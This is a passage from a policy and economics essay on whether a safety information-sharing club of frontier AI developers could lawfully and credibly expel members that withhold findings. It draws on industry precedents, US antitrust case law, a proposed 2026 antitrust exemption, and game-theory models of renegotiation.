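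The members were slow to take on tasks. By the end of June 2017, the lists' administrator, who writes as Solar Designer, had drawn up 22 tasks and asked for volunteers. He wrote that some members were already helping, but that none had explicitly taken responsibility for a task and much of the work fell back on him. In a message that Openwall archived, he warned that the alternative to improvement was to shut the lists down.

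A day later, a representative of the software company Wind River offered to help more with some of the administration, but said the company lacked the time or ability to do it all. The administrator replied in *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists* (Solar Designer, 2017) that this made no sense to him, because all the administrative tasks together took about an hour a day on average. Amazon agreed to take on several tasks, but the administrator pointed out that still no one had volunteered to lead the job of watching for leaks. In mid-July, Seifried (2017) accepted two technical tasks for Red Hat, which he said the company generally did anyway.

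Public pressure therefore produced some contributions without a confirmed expulsion. Almost no members had volunteered, so removing all those who hadn't would have been pointless. Closing the list would have hurt diligent members too, as ending all exchange would in the five-member example. But a threat to close it was fairly believable coming from Solar Designer, because closure would have relieved him of the work.

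The administrator also judged contributions largely by impression. He thought Red Hat usually wrote the fixes for the flaws it brought to the list, which he called a great contribution, but he had collected no statistics. Even a club with a written duty to contribute may lack the records it needs to expel a member for neglecting that duty.

The Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit through which security companies exchange information about attacks, counted its members' contributions. Its 2017 platform required members to automate their contributions and meet a daily minimum, according to The Hans India (2017). The alliance also planned to give members more access as the value and volume of their contributions rose. The ISAO Standards Organization says that every member has a minimum sharing requirement, and SOCRadar, a company that joined as an affiliate, says its own minimum is weekly.

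No company is publicly confirmed to have lost its membership for missing the minimum. The threat of expulsion may work so well that the alliance never has to carry it out, much as the laboratory groups needed few expulsions. The alliance may also tolerate members that fall short, or let them leave quietly. The public record does not show which explanation is correct.

The alliance could expel a member without losing much information. It had 36 members in September 2022 (Cyber Threat Alliance, 2022), so if all contributed equally, each remaining member would lose about 3% of the information it received from others when one left, compared with a fifth in the Frontier Model Forum. A daily minimum would also work poorly for AI developers, because a developer may go months without finding a serious new jailbreak, while security companies constantly find malicious files and web addresses, which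 software can count. The planned reward for more valuable contributions would be easier to copy, though somebody would have to judge their value.

### X and the other large platforms

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is closer to a club of AI developers, because large competitors founded it. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set it up in June 2017, according to GIFCT's *About Our Leadership*. Members share hashes, digital fingerprints that let a platform recognise a known terrorist image or video without receiving the file. GIFCT (2025) reported that the forum had 33 member platforms at the end of 2024 and that its database held about 2.3 million hashes.

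To join GIFCT, a platform must publicly prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity, be able to act on reports of it and publish regular transparency reports, among other conditions. Each platform that uses GIFCT's hash database decides how far to engage with it. Members can comment on whether a hash belongs in the database, but only about 2% of hashes had received any feedback by the end of 2024. GIFCT responded by looking into what was discouraging members from taking part.

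GIFCT has graduated sanctions for misuse of its shared technology. Its code of ethics (GIFCT, 2022) provides for temporary bans from particular tools, then a permanent ban or loss of membership for an extreme violation or a pattern of violations, and finally legal action. A platform that used other members' hashes properly but added few of its own would not obviously violate the code.

The forum's most awkward member was X, which had helped found it as Twitter and was renamed under Elon Musk. In August 2024, The Sunday Times reported that other members believed X's membership and board seat undermined the group's credibility. They were concerned about posts by Hamas on the platform, according to the Khaleej Times. New India Abroad's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility* reports that Musk had also let banned extremists return and dismissed much of the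 content moderation staff. The complaint was that X no longer met the standards expected of a member. Nobody was reported to have accused it of leaking hashes or supplying too few.

By July 2025, when GIFCT published its report on the previous year, the board consisted of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube. The report still listed X among the platforms that used the hash database or were connecting to it. It gives no reason for X's absence from the board, so the absence is not a confirmed penalty. It also doesn't look like an expulsion, because GIFCT promises in its code to explain publicly whenever it revokes a membership. Members have since elected Discord and Twitch to the board for 2026, according to GIFCT's *Governance*.

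Whatever the reason, X lost its say in running the forum but apparently kept its access to the shared information. The ladder of sanctions for an AI club has a similar step, the loss of a vote. Keeping X connected made sense for the other platforms, since terrorist videos that spread on X can easily reach them too. Money may also have mattered. Members contributed $3.2 million in 2024, slightly less than the forum spent, and those in the top tier gave more than $750,000 each. One top-tier contribution would be at least 23% of the total, though GIFCT does not publish what X paid.

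Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, joined GIFCT in 2025, along with TikTok and five other platforms, according to the group's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

### A programme without explicit sanctions

The American chemical industry's trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989 in response to public distrust (Lenox 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Members promised to improve their environmental and safety performance, but the programme had no explicit penalty for those that didn't. A better reputation for the industry would benefit every member, including any that left the work to others.

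In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested two opposing views of self-regulation programmes. Supporters expected membership to spread good practice because companies tend to copy what their peers regard as normal, while critics expected companies to join for the reputation and then do little. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome even strong pressure to conform, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

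The programme later changed. When Lenox presented further research in 2002, an industry representative replied that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party checks (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Lenox agreed that the industry as a whole was becoming cleaner, but attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Basta, writing in the trade press, called the programme's development remarkable and singled out its mandatory compliance and auditing.

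King has since argued that effective programmes need impartial checks on compliance and some outside pressure, such as campaigning organisations or the threat of regulation. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he adds that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's work with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The 2000 finding therefore describes the programme before these reforms. The reforms don't show that expulsion was what the programme had lacked, because they introduced outside checks and compulsory standards, and these accounts mention no company that the association expelled.

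An information club has one advantage over Responsible Care, because it can at least stop sending its findings to a company it has expelled. Nash points out that a chemical company can enjoy many of a trade association's collective benefits, such as lobbying, without joining.

### Do clubs spare large members that give too little?

Clubs might exclude leakers and peripheral members far more readily than large members that contribute too little. The six arrangements provide seven cases because Microsoft restricted access twice.

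| Case | Problem | Could the others easily do without the member? | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPP, 2012 | Leak | Yes | Microsoft, the central supplier | Expulsion |
| MAPP, 2025 | Suspected leak, no company named | Yes | Microsoft, the central supplier | Less detail, and later |
| OpenBSD after KRACK | Early fix, with permission | Yes | The researcher who supplied the information | Later notice announced |
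| linux-distros | Too few volunteers | Yes for one member, no for most of them | An administrator | Public pressure, no confirmed removal |
| Cyber Threat Alliance | No confirmed breach | Probably | The alliance | No confirmed removal |
| GIFCT and X | Weak moderation | Less easily | Unclear | X off the board but still listed for hash sharing |
| Responsible Care, before its reforms | Members falling short of their promises | Unclear | A trade association | No explicit sanctions |

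The pattern fits the expectation, but seven cases cannot confirm it. In all three cases where someone lost access to information, a central supplier made the decision, the others could do without the recipient, and the supplier feared a leak. Any one of these conditions might explain the outcome. Separating them would require seeing how a club treated a large contributor that leaked, or a minor member that read without contributing. X is the closest example of a large member that a club spared, but the complaint against it was about moderation rather than leaking.

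All three conditions probably matter. A leak can carry evidence of its source, as the markers in the Windows code did, while withholding is much harder to prove. A leak also makes it dangerous to keep supplying the member, so exclusion protects the club even if it deters nobody, which isn't true of excluding a free-rider. A central supplier that cuts off a recipient doesn't have to persuade other companies to forgo information they get from that recipient. The Frontier Model Forum's members are meant to learn from one another, so Microsoft's readiness to expel DPTech is weak evidence of whether they would expel a developer that supplies much of what they know.

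The public record probably also exaggerates how much more often clubs exclude members for leaking than for contributing too little. When attack code appears on a public forum, the company has to respond publicly, but a club can let an inactive member's access lapse without telling anyone. Microsoft says it keeps some of its steps against misuse confidential, and under GIFCT's code, public reports include only anonymous summaries of temporary bans.

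## May competitors lawfully expel a rival?

Microsoft acted alone when it expelled DPTech. If the members of a safety information club expelled a developer, several competitors would be agreeing not to deal with another, which lawyers call a group boycott. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, or "per se", whatever the firms' justification. They judge the rest under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. An expelled developer would prefer the per se rule, because it could then win without proving that competition had suffered.

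### Three Supreme Court cases

The Associated Press (AP) was an information club whose members included 1,179 of the 1,803 English-language daily newspapers in the United States, with 83% of total circulation. Each member had to send AP the news that arose in its own district and could not supply that news to anyone else. AP could fine or suspend a member that broke the rules. The members could also vote to expel a member for any reason they thought sufficient, with no appeal.

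A newspaper could easily join the Associated Press (AP) if it competed with no existing member. If it competed with a member that objected, it needed a majority vote and had to pay 10% of the regular fees AP had collected from the newspaper's local competitors since 1900. For a new morning paper in New York, that came to more than $1.4 million.

The government challenged these rules and won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945). AP argued that its news was not indispensable because other agencies also sold news. The Court rejected indispensability as the test. It reasoned that a newspaper without AP's service was likely to be at a disadvantage, and that AP could not make an arrangement to stifle competition lawful by presenting it as a condition of membership.

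AP could still restrict membership, provided that an applicant's direct competitors had no power over the terms of admission and AP ignored the effect on those competitors' business. The lower court had declined to rule that keeping news within the membership was illegal by itself, and the Supreme Court left that decision in place.

Fair procedure was central to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that did not belong to the Exchange but relied on private telephone lines to firms that did. In February 1959, the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect the lines. It gave Silver no warning, and when he travelled to New York to ask why, it told him that its policy was not to give reasons. Silver's side said that one of his firms soon stopped operating.

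The Court held that this was a group boycott and illegal per se unless another law justified it. Exchanges were expected to police themselves under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, so the Act could justify some boycotts, but not one that the Exchange had imposed without telling Silver the charges or letting him answer them. The decision was collective even though the member firms had never voted on his case, because they had agreed in advance to obey the Exchange.

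The third case is the closest to a club expelling a member. Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers. In 1978, its members voted to expel one of them, Pacific Stationery, without giving it notice, a reason or a hearing. Northwest later said that Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership. Pacific believed that the other members were punishing it for running a wholesale business as well as a shop.

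In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed an appeals court ruling that a cooperative's expulsion of Pacific was illegal per se because Pacific had received no hearing. The Court held that the lack of a hearing could not make an expulsion illegal per se, just as holding one could not make an illegal boycott lawful. To invoke the per se rule, Pacific had to show that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for effective competition, and it had not tried to show either.

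The Court sent the case back without declaring the expulsion lawful, so that the appeals court could review the trial judge's rule-of-reason finding that competition had not suffered.

### Would a safety club pass?

A club of leading developers would be much more exposed to an antitrust challenge than a regional stationery cooperative. If its members included most of the companies that can build frontier models, as the Frontier Model Forum's do, an expelled developer could reasonably argue that the club had market power.

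An expelled developer would find it harder to show that the club's findings were essential, because it can search for jailbreaks itself, read published research and hire outside testers. It would need evidence that these were poor substitutes, for instance that attackers were defeating its safeguards with techniques the other members had already blocked, and that customers were leaving as a result. Without that evidence, it could still sue under the rule of reason. The club could not safely defend itself by arguing that its findings were merely useful, since the Associated Press lost with a similar argument.

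Expulsion from a more valuable club is therefore a stronger penalty, but it is also open to a stronger legal objection. Suppose that in the five-member example each contribution were worth 4 to every other member instead of 2. An expelled member would then lose a net benefit of 13 a period instead of 5, and a discount factor of only 3/16 would be enough to sustain sharing. But the expelled developer could point to a much larger disadvantage. Pacific's loss was small by comparison. In its last year as a member, it had sales of about $7.6 million and received about $10,000 in rebates, and after its expulsion it could still buy from the cooperative without the rebate.

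The club would need a plausible reason why expulsion makes the exchange work better, and it has one, because members will stop sending findings if others can read them without contributing. In the Northwest case, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a purchasing cooperative has to set and enforce reasonable rules. It added that retaliation against a competitor would be a more troubling motive, and that a court might infer that motive if the expulsion had little to do with the cooperative's legitimate purposes. A club that expelled a fast-growing rival for one late report, after forgiving an older member for several, would give a court reason to infer retaliation.

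A lighter penalty would reduce the legal risk but not remove it. The Court observed that dealing with a competitor on worse terms might also be illegal per se if it left the competitor at a severe disadvantage. A developer that received every finding six months late could make that argument. Its case would be weaker if the club still sent it urgent warnings, as the club should for the public's sake.

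European competition law also covers agreements between rivals. In a 2023 regulation on joint research and development, the European Commission describes such cooperation as most likely to promote progress when the parties contribute complementary skills, assets or activities (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). This supports requiring members to contribute, but it does not settle when they may expel a competitor that fails to.

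### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

Developers also worry that sharing safety information could itself break antitrust law. Felstead points out that the possibility of a case may deter them even if the worry is unfounded. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows. Later that year, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors.

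The agencies had not replaced them with guidance on AI security when Just Security published *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* in 2026. The article reports Meserole's testimony that the Frontier Model Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. They had not discussed how to counter it.

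In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that leading developers could coordinate on safety standards. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, according to Fladgate. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", or companies protecting themselves from new competitors. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to coordinate on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

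Whether competitors need legal protection probably depends on what they want to do together. Sharing a jailbreak with a rival doesn't reduce what either company sells. Agreeing to delay new models might, and Just Security warns that courts could treat such an agreement as a restriction of output, which is potentially illegal per se. Amodei's essay called for slower development as well as common standards, so he had more reason to want legal protection than a company that only wanted to exchange findings.

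A bill already before Congress covered both activities. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July, with a companion effort in the House. It would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law:

- exchanging information or assistance about serious AI security risks, in good faith and exclusively to deal with those risks
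- agreeing to delay or limit a model in order to reduce such risks, after giving written notice to the Department of Justice.

The risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control over an AI system, and theft or distillation of models by countries such as China. Companies that received information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, names the Frontier Model Forum among the bodies through which companies could use the exemption. Google endorsed the bill.

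The bill would do little to protect an expulsion, because its exemption for exchanging information does not permit "boycotting", which it does not define. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), an earlier version from June, contains the same exclusion. A club could argue that removing a free-rider under a fair rule is not a boycott, but it would have to persuade a court.

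Two other provisions of the U.S. Senate bill would make an expulsion harder to defend even if the exemption applied. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct served another purpose. This might be difficult for competitors that also stood to gain customers from the expulsion. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop their conduct by showing that it would probably increase AI security risks overall, as it might if the expelled developer's models became easier to attack.

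In mid-September, Claims Journal cited an unnamed source who said that Congress had added the bill to the annual defence bill. It also reported that any AI proposal had only a slim chance of passing before the end of the year.

### Should Congress grant an exemption?

Supporters mainly cite speed and uncertainty. Attackers may copy a jailbreak before a company's lawyers can finish assessing an exchange, and Just Security notes that formal advice from the agencies often takes months. Agency guidance would be quicker to use but would not protect companies from private lawsuits or state-law claims.

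Cybersecurity provides a precedent. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Enough doubt remained that Congress passed an explicit exemption in 2015. The article is not neutral, since its writers developed an earlier legislative proposal and advised the sponsors' offices on the 2026 bill. It acknowledges, though, that the 2015 law may have done more to clarify what companies could do than to change it.

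An exemption could also make free-riding easier to detect. Currently, a member that withholds a finding can blame its lawyers, and the others cannot easily tell whether that is the real reason. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, said in the announcement by Senator Adam Schiff's office that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent".

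Opponents of an exemption can reply that the Forum's members already exchange jailbreaks without one, and that OpenAI sees no need for it. Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation, and an exemption would remove neither. Ferguson worries that frontier companies could use coordination to entrench their position.

That concern is much stronger for expulsion than for sharing. If rivals share a jailbreak, a newcomer loses nothing it had before. But members who could expel competitors without fear of a lawsuit could use a safety rule to weaken whichever member threatened them most. The exclusion for boycotts therefore seems sensible, even though it leaves a club unsure whether its most severe penalty is lawful.

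### Procedures that reduce the risk

A fair hearing is not a complete defence. In the Northwest case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that its earlier comments about hearings, made in Silver, applied only to bodies that claimed authority under a statute such as the Securities Exchange Act. A voluntary safety club has no such statute. Good procedure would still help the club prove why it expelled a member, and would make it less likely to expel the wrong one.

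A club should first set out in writing which findings members must report, how soon they must report them, and which omissions could lead to expulsion. Northwest and Pacific were still arguing years later about which rule the expulsion had enforced, and the minutes of the directors' meeting did not settle the question. When a club expels a member, it should record its reasons and how it treated other members for similar conduct.

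Before any decision, the accused developer should receive notice of the charges and the evidence, then a chance to answer them at a hearing. In Silver, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that accusers are more careful when they have to disclose the basis of a charge, and that the accused can often correct one-sided information. It also thought a stock exchange could hold hearings quickly when it had to, and could limit attendance to the parties and necessary witnesses. A club would need both options, since its evidence might include techniques that still worked.

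The decision-maker should be independent of the accused developer's competitors. Under the ladder of penalties described earlier, outside experts establish the facts, but three of the other four members must approve an expulsion, and that vote is the ladder's weakest point legally. The AP ruling concerned admission, but the objection to letting direct competitors decide a newspaper's access to the news applies equally to removing a member. A club could let the outside experts make the final decision instead. The expulsion would still be a collective act, as the disconnection of Silver's lines was, but the developer would find it harder to argue that its rivals had acted to gain customers.

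An expelled developer should be able to apply again. Expulsion would end its old membership permanently, but the club could promise to consider a new application after a year if the developer had handed over the findings it withheld and let an outside evaluator check its reporting. This would limit the harm to the developer and support the club's claim that it expelled the developer to secure contributions rather than to weaken a competitor.

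Guaranteeing the developer's return after a year would also weaken the deterrent. If each period in the five-member example is a quarter and δ is 0.9, a member loses about 15.5 from a year outside the club, compared with 45 from permanent exclusion. The club would therefore need a detection probability of about 19% to deter withholding, up from 7% with permanent exclusion. The same independent panel should decide on readmission. If the remaining members could set the price, they might recreate the charges that AP's members used to keep competitors out.

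## Is it credible to expel a major AI developer when the club is worthless without it?

A club may be unwilling to expel a member even when it has a lawful reason and a fair procedure. In the example where members find equal amounts, four of them could expel a free-rider and carry on sharing. But developers differ in how much they find, and if one supplies most of what the others learn, expelling it may leave them with a club not worth running.

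### One major member and four small ones

Suppose the club now consists of one major developer and four small ones. The numbers are again illustrative. In each period, the major developer's findings are worth 6 to every other member, and each small member's are worth 0.5. Contributing costs each member 1. Membership costs another 0.6, for staff, secure systems and legal work, whether or not the member contributes.

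| | Receives | Pays | Nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The major | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Each small member | 6 + 3 × 0.5 = 7.5 | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| Each small member without the major | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.6 | −0.1 |

Without the major, the small members would do better to close the club and get 0. Each of them would therefore lose 5.9 a period by expelling it, almost 15 times the 0.4 the major would lose. In the equal club, the offender lost 5 and each innocent member lost 2.

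The major gains little from membership because the small members send it so little, which makes it hard to deter even if expulsion is certain. It would save 1 now by withholding everything and lose 0.4 in every later period, so it contributes only if δ is at least 5/7, or about 0.71. The threshold was 3/8 in the equal club, and it is about 0.15 for a small member here. If the major saw a 5% chance each month of no longer needing the club, the club would have to catch and expel it within about six and a half months, compared with 19 months in the equal club.

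### How little could the major contribute?

The threat of expulsion is credible only if the small members would vote to carry it out once the club has proof that the major has been sending half its findings. If they expel the major, each gets 0 from then on. If they keep it and it goes on sending half, each nets 3 + 1.5 − 1.6 = 2.9, so they keep it. The major can predict this vote, so it sends half, which also halves what it loses by contributing, and nets 0.9 instead of 0.4.

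The same reasoning applies to smaller contributions.

| Share of its findings that the major sends | The major nets | Each small member nets |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| Half | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| One tenth | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| One sixtieth | 1.38 | 0 |
| None | 1.4 | −0.1 |

The small members prefer to keep a major as long as it sends more than 1/60 of its full amount. In practice the major would send a little more than that, because small members with so little to lose would start withholding too. At δ = 0.9, they start once the major sends less than about 3.5%.

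If the major sends nothing, the small members lose nothing by expelling it, and closing the club saves each of them 0.1 a period. But they may hope that it will start contributing again. At δ = 0.9, waiting is worthwhile if they see even a 0.2% chance each period that the major will permanently return to contributing in full. The major can also remove their reason to expel it by sending a few minor jailbreaks.

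### Why members would drop the penalty

In game theory, players renegotiate when they agree, after a breach, to drop the punishment because all of them would gain. Under the usual test, a threat is credible if no player would gain by backing out alone. Farrell and Maskin (1989) argued in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that this test is too easy to pass when players can talk to each other.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each when both cooperate and 0 each when neither does. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 3, and the partner gets −1. The players could threaten to stop cooperating for good after any breach. This threat is credible by the usual test, because once both had stopped, neither would gain by cooperating alone. But both would gain by resuming cooperation together, and a player who expects that to happen has little reason to fear the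 threat.

Farrell and Maskin therefore rule out any plan that could lead the players to a point where they would all rather switch to another part of it. The players can still sustain cooperation in this game because a different penalty meets this condition. The offender cooperates for one period while the victim does not, and then both return to normal. The victim gets 3 during the penalty instead of 2, so it has no reason to cut it short. The offender gets −1 but accepts the penalty because refusing would only delay its return to 2. This penalty deters cheating if δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for a permanent breakdown.

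Expulsion fails the test even in the equal club, because readmitting an expelled member would raise that member's payoff from 0 to 5 and everyone else's from 3 to 5. The temptation to readmit is much greater in the unequal club, where the small members lose everything if they expel the major developer.

A milder penalty like Farrell and Maskin's could work better than expulsion against the major developer. The developer would keep sending its findings for one period while receiving none. The small members would still net 5.9, so they would have no reason to waive the penalty. The developer would net −1.6 in that period and would accept only if δ was at least 0.8, since otherwise it would do better to leave.

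But the club has little room to punish a member that gains so little. In another of Farrell and Maskin's examples, two patient firms that compete on price can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least almost a third of it. If one firm's share is smaller, any penalty that leaves it worse off also hurts its rival. In the unequal club, the major gets 0.4 of a total gain of 24, or less than 2%. The comparison is loose, because a club can cut off one member's information without reducing what the others receive.

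Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. Eric van Damme had already shown the result for the prisoner's dilemma directly, so it does not depend on that proof alone. Farrell and Maskin doubted that their test was right for more than two players, since some players might strike a separate deal. A major developer could do that by privately promising two small members its best findings in return for their votes.

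### The same problem in environmental treaties

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, applied the idea of renegotiation to treaties. Diplomats meet face to face, so they can easily agree to overlook a breach if punishing it would hurt them all. The countries in his model are equally large, and each benefits from the others' efforts whether or not it contributes, as with protecting the ozone layer. The others can punish a country only by reducing their own efforts, which also harms them.

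Suppose z of N countries cooperate. Each of those countries gets dz − c, where c is the cost of cooperating, and each of the rest gets bz. After a breach, the offender has to cooperate for a period while the others hold back, so each of the others gets b. If they forgave the offender immediately, each would get dN − c. They will carry out the penalty only if b is at least as large, which means

N ≤ (b + c)/d.

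With b = d = 3 and c = 4, at most two countries can sustain full cooperation. Five countries would each gain 11 a period from full cooperation, but could not sustain it. With b = d = 1 and c = 149, as many as 150 countries can sustain it, but each gains only 1. Treaties with many members therefore last mainly where they achieve little. Barrett first described this result in 1994, and Finus, Furini and Rohrer have since fully proved it in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*.

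An information club can stop sending findings to one member while the rest go on sharing, which Barrett's countries cannot do, so expulsion can work among equals. But if the club would close without its major developer, the other members can punish that developer only by giving up the exchange themselves, as countries would have to do. Barrett points out that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer added a separate deterrent by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

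### Would expelling one member deter the others?

A club might accept a loss now to show other members that it will carry out its threats. This argument fails in the unequal club, because expelling the major developer closes the club and leaves no members to deter.

Expulsion looks more credible in a club with several major members. Suppose there are three majors and two small members, with the same values and costs as before, and one major starts sending only half its findings. If the club expelled it, each small member would lose another 3 a period. But if the club kept it, the other two majors might also cut their contributions in half, and each small member would lose 6. In that case, the small members would do better to expel the first offender.

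Each expulsion makes the next one less credible. After the first, two majors remain. If one of them starts sending half, the club can't credibly threaten to expel it, because the last major would then receive only 1 a period from the small members while giving up 1.6, and would leave or cut its own contribution. The remaining majors know this, so the first expulsion does not deter them, and the club has no reason to carry it out.

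This reasoning assumes that everyone can work out exactly what the others would lose. But a developer cannot be sure how much the other members value its findings, and might conclude from one expulsion that they are willing to bear heavy losses. A large club, or one that expected to recruit, would also have more chances to benefit from a tough reputation. In a club of five or six developers, deterring the others is probably a good reason to expel a minor member but a weak reason to expel a major one.

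### Could a binding rule remove the choice?

Barrett limits his theory to countries partly because companies can write lawful cooperation into a contract that courts will enforce. A club's members could sign a contract that automatically expels any member an independent panel finds guilty of serious withholding. The small members' reluctance would then not matter, because they would have no vote on expulsion.

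The parties to a contract can usually agree to waive it. After a breach by the major, all five members would gain from a waiver, and none would want to go to court. The club could require unanimous consent for a waiver. Farrell and Maskin describe a similar idea from the economist Peter de Marzo that would let any player insist at any time on returning to the original plan. Patient players can sustain many more agreements with that power. But in the unequal club, even the strictest small member would lose 5.9 a period by insisting on the original plan.

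The power to insist on expulsion would have to belong to someone who loses nothing if the club closes. That excludes the club's secretariat, whose staff would lose their jobs. Outside experts with other sources of income would be better suited. Even then, the small members could expel the major developer and immediately form a new club with it. A contract could prevent this only by forbidding them to exchange findings with the expelled developer elsewhere, which would make the antitrust problem worse.

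If nobody can waive the expulsion rule, the club will close even when the panel convicts the major by mistake. If such mistakes happened in 5% of periods, the value of a small member's membership would fall from 59 to about 41 at δ = 0.9, even if everyone always contributed, so the members might reasonably refuse to sign.

The rule also would not deter the major very strongly. At δ = 0.9 and without false accusations, the club would need about a 28% chance of detecting withholding in each period, compared with 7% in the equal club. With a 5% false accusation rate, these figures rise to about 45% and 15%. A binding rule is still the most promising of these replies, because it addresses the actual weakness of the threat, which is that the people who decide on expulsion also bear the loss.

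### Would angry members expel it anyway?

People sometimes punish others even when they lose money by doing it. The students in Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment voted to expel free-riders although each expulsion cost them money. If the major developer believes that its rivals are angry enough to do the same, the threat of expulsion can work even though the rivals would lose money by carrying it out.

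The major can be deterred without being certain that it would be expelled. Suppose it is considering sending only half its findings from now on, which would raise its payoff from 0.4 to 0.9 a period. At δ = 0.9, it does better to contribute in full if it sees at least a 14% chance each period that the others will expel it in anger. At δ = 0.75, the chance has to be about 42%. A modest risk of irrational expulsion can therefore restrain a patient major, but a developer that expects to win the race soon would probably take the risk.

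Whether companies would behave this way is a matter of judgement. The students' expulsions cost each remaining member only a few cents a round, while a small member of the unequal club would lose all the benefits of membership by expelling the major developer. Executives can hold grudges too, but lawyers and a board would probably review the decision, which would give tempers time to cool. The company would also have to explain to shareholders why it had given up its best source of warnings.

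Members are most likely to get angry after a blatant betrayal, such as concealing an attack method that criminals later use against another member. If a major developer instead shares a little less information each year, there is no single betrayal to provoke the others. The club would also find this kind of withholding the hardest to prove.

### Could a rival take its place?

A club would be freer to expel its major developer if another developer might soon supply the same findings. Suppose the small members expel a major developer that shares only half its findings, then keep the club open at a loss of 0.1 per period while they look for a replacement. At δ = 0.9, this is better than tolerating the offender if the chance of finding a full contributor is at least 11% in each period. If the major developer shares 90% of its findings, expelling it is better only if a replacement is certain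 to arrive after one period.

This calculation rests on assumptions that favor the club. A replacement would be as indispensable as the developer it replaced, and could start withholding information for the same reason. The club would also gain more by admitting the newcomer without expelling anyone, unless the newcomer refused to contribute fully while another member withheld information. Replacement helps most when the club has several strong contributors at once, so that none is indispensable.

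Some evidence suggests that no developer stays ahead for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

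These figures are for models. Companies change places less often, because a company that replaces its own leading model stays in the lead. But a developer can go a long time without leading and still be very close to the front. In 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had given Anthropic its first lead on the index in over a year. The last Anthropic model to lead before it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out in June 2024. Fable 5 scored 161, only one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

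It is also doubtful that leading in capability is what makes a developer's safety findings valuable. The answer probably differs among the kinds of information that the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers:

- Capabilities of concern depend most on the lead, because the most capable model is likely to be the first to show a new danger. If rivals catch up within weeks, however, the leader's warning is valuable mainly for the time it gives them to prepare.
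- Vulnerabilities depend more on how many people look for them and how skilled they are. A company that falls to second place keeps its security team, and its jailbreaks may still work on the new leader's model.
- Threats depend on who attacks the company. A developer with a great many users will see attacks that a smaller rival with a slightly better model does not.

Frequent changes in the lead are therefore weak evidence of how easily a club could replace its best contributor. A newcomer could top the index with a small security team and little to share, while a developer that had not led for years could remain the club's most important member. A record of which members first reported the findings that the others used would be better evidence, but no club of AI developers has published one.

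### Which developers would be indispensable?

Since outsiders can't see what each member of the Frontier Model Forum contributes, any answer is a judgement based on indirect signs.

The most likely club of three is Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, they already use the Forum to help one another detect distillation, though antitrust worries limit what they share. Companies can share information about distillation more easily than about jailbreaks, because a company that reports a distillation attempt helps its rivals against a common competitor.

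In a club of three, every member would probably be indispensable. Expelling one would leave two, and in the equal example two members have no reason to share. Their dependence on one another still gives them some protection, because if one member sent less than half its findings, the other two would do better to close the club, and the offender would lose its benefits as well. In the unequal club, the major developer could send as little as 1/60 of its findings before the others would do better to close the club.

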